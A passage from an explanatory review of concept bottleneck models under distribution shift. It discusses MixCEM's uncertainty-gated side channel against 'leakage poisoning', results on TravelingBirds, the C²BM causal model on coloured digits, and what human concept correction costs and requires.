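A person who confirms the concept sets p_k to 1, which selects c_k⁺(x). But the network computed that vector from the noisy image, and the noise has moved it away from the vectors the label predictor was trained on. In two-dimensional maps of these vectors, clean and noisy images formed separate clusters, even after every concept had been corrected. The side channel that made up for missing concepts on familiar images therefore spoils the prediction on unfamiliar ones, even when the concepts are right. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

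### Closing the side channel when the detector is unsure

MixCEM, the model that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose, tries to use the side channel only on familiar images. It relies on their observation that concept predictions became much less certain on noisy images. Each concept has a pair of fixed vectors, which are the same for every image, and a pair of residuals computed from the image. The vector for "present" is

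c_k⁺ = c̄_k⁺ + (1 − H(p_k))·r_k⁺(x),

where c̄_k⁺ is the fixed vector, r_k⁺(x) is the residual, and H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. The vector for "absent" has the same form. When the detector is 99% sure of a concept, the residual keeps 92% of its strength. At 70% it keeps 12%, and at 50% it vanishes. A correction changes which vector the model selects, but the residual is still scaled by the detector's original uncertainty. If the formula used the corrected probability, H would be zero and the residual would return at full strength.

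The label predictor also has to work when the residuals are missing, so training minimises

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ_c·L_C + λ_p·L_Y(f(c̄), y),

where c̄ combines the fixed vectors according to the true concepts. The last term penalises wrong labels when every concept is correct and the side channel is closed. Training also drops residuals at random and replaces some predicted concepts with true ones. A calibration step afterwards adjusts the predicted probabilities, since an overconfident detector would leave the side channel open.

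In the test on animals with only nine concepts, correcting all nine brought MixCEM's accuracy to 98.0% on clean images and 83.7% on noisy ones. The concept embedding model scored about 48 points lower on the noisy images. Correcting concepts on noisy images usually kept MixCEM near or above the required minimum. The exceptions were CIFAR-10 and, briefly, a task with celebrity faces, where the researchers blame unreliable concept labels. The remaining gap of 14 points between clean and noisy animal images suggests that MixCEM only partially closes the side channel, though some of that gap could also come from losing useful information about the missing concepts.

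MixCEM kept an advantage under several other shifts. On images shrunk to a quarter of their size, with every concept corrected, it was up to about 20 points more accurate than the concept embedding model. It also did better on blurred, rotated and rescaled images. In a task closer to a real change of setting, models had to judge whether 11 digits added up to more than a threshold, with concept labels for only five of the digits. The models were trained on handwritten digits and tested on digits from photographs of house numbers. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUROC was about 0.31 above the concept embedding model's but only 0.03 above that of ProbCBM, a probabilistic model that replaces each corrected concept with a learned average vector.

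Without correction, MixCEM's advantage was much smaller. On bird images with 22 concepts and 5% noise, it was 29.7% accurate, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model, although both had scored above 74% on clean images. Beyond 10% noise, it was about as accurate as the other models. On the noisy animal images, MixCEM and the concept embedding model both scored about 17%. The tables for noisy images include no end-to-end model, so they don't show whether any of these concept models withstands noise better than a model without concepts.

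### TravelingBirds with a side channel

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained their models on TravelingBirds, where Koh and colleagues had found strict bottlenecks more accurate than an end-to-end model on swapped backgrounds. With a reduced list of 22 concepts, MixCEM was the most accurate model on the swapped backgrounds, both before and after correction. With all 22 concepts corrected, it beat another side-channel model, the intervention-aware concept embedding model, by more than 10 points. But with the full list and no correction, ProbCBM, the joint bottleneck and the hybrid bottleneck were all more accurate than MixCEM.

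Like leakage, a side channel can make up for missing concepts or reintroduce information about the background. The full list of concepts already determines the species, so a side channel used with the full list adds little except the background.

The researchers hypothesize that concept representations shared by all images, like those of ProbCBM and the joint bottleneck, block information unrelated to the concepts, so a model has to find features that also work for birds on unusual backgrounds. The hybrid bottleneck doesn't fit this explanation well. It also did better than MixCEM, even though background information could pass freely through its unlabelled units.

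MixCEM may also close the side channel less effectively when backgrounds are misleading than when images are noisy. Noise makes a concept detector uncertain, but if one species always appeared in coffee shops during training, the detector may be confidently wrong about the concepts of a cuckoo pictured in one. The residuals would then keep most of their strength. Measuring the detectors' uncertainty on the swapped backgrounds would test this. The penalty in concept-credible models acts during training, so it does not depend on the detector being uncertain at test time.

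### Correcting a digit when its colour misleads

A misleading rule in the label predictor is another obstacle to correction. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores et al., 2025) tested this with coloured handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the concepts were the digit and its colour. All the odd digits were green in training, whereas all the even digits were green at test time.

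Ordinary bottlenecks connect every concept to the label, so they can learn that green means odd. The causally reliable model, C²BM, arranges the concepts and the label in a graph of causes and effects, and predicts each variable from its direct causes. An algorithm proposes links based on the data, and a language model that can consult documents is used to check whether uncertain links are causal. In this experiment, the algorithm proposed a link between colour and parity, and the language model removed it.

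Every model, including C²BM, still failed on the reversed colours. The graph constrains how the model predicts labels from concepts, but the image encoder had also learned the correlation. De Felice and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method, since the encoder is not guaranteed to work on unfamiliar inputs.

Supplying the true digit raised C²BM's accuracy to about 90%, a larger improvement than in any of the other concept models, whose label predictors still used colour. Supplying the true colour made no difference to any model, probably because the models already recognised the colours correctly. Correcting concept values cannot repair a label predictor that draws the wrong conclusion from a correct value. That requires removing the link between the concept and the label, as C²BM did, or deleting the concept and retraining.

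Even 90% is lower than one might expect, because the digit settles whether a number is odd or even. The rest of the error may come from a side channel. C²BM predicts each variable as a weighted sum of its causes, but a network computes the weights afresh from every image:

v_i = Σ θ_ij(x)·v_j.

After a person corrects the digit, C²BM still computes the weights θ_ij(x) from an image in unfamiliar colours. This dependence on the image lets C²BM stay accurate when concepts are missing, but it may also make the model vulnerable to the poisoning that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe.

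### What correction costs and requires

A robust model keeps its accuracy under shift without help, while a correctable model regains accuracy when a person supplies the true concepts. On noisy bird images, the joint bottleneck was correctable but not robust, with accuracy rising from 14.4% to 98.0% after correction. A study that reports only accuracy after correction can therefore hide how poorly the detector works under shift.

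Correction is also labour-intensive. On the noisy bird photographs, the joint bottleneck needed corrections to about 11 of the 28 concept groups per photograph before it exceeded its uncorrected accuracy on clean photographs. The researchers chose the groups at random, and asking about the most informative ones first should reduce the number. Still, someone has to work on every image, whereas retraining the first stage of the retinal system once for a new scanner was enough for all later scans.

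The simulated corrections in these experiments also give the model more information than a real person would. The majority labels in CUB identify the species, so supplying all of them amounts to naming it. A real observer would describe the individual bird, which often doesn't match those labels, so accuracy after real corrections would probably be lower.

The person must also be able to recognise the concept in the shifted image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that if noise makes a concept unrecognisable to an expert, nobody can correct it, and MixCEM may not fully block the poisoned information. Someone also has to suspect that the predictions are wrong, which is harder when the detector's confidence stays high.

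Correction makes the most sense when concepts are easier to judge than labels. A volunteer who can't tell sparrow species apart can still report the shape of a bird's bill. But a radiologist who checks every finding on an X-ray may be able to make the diagnosis in the same time, in which case the corrected model adds little beyond a second opinion.
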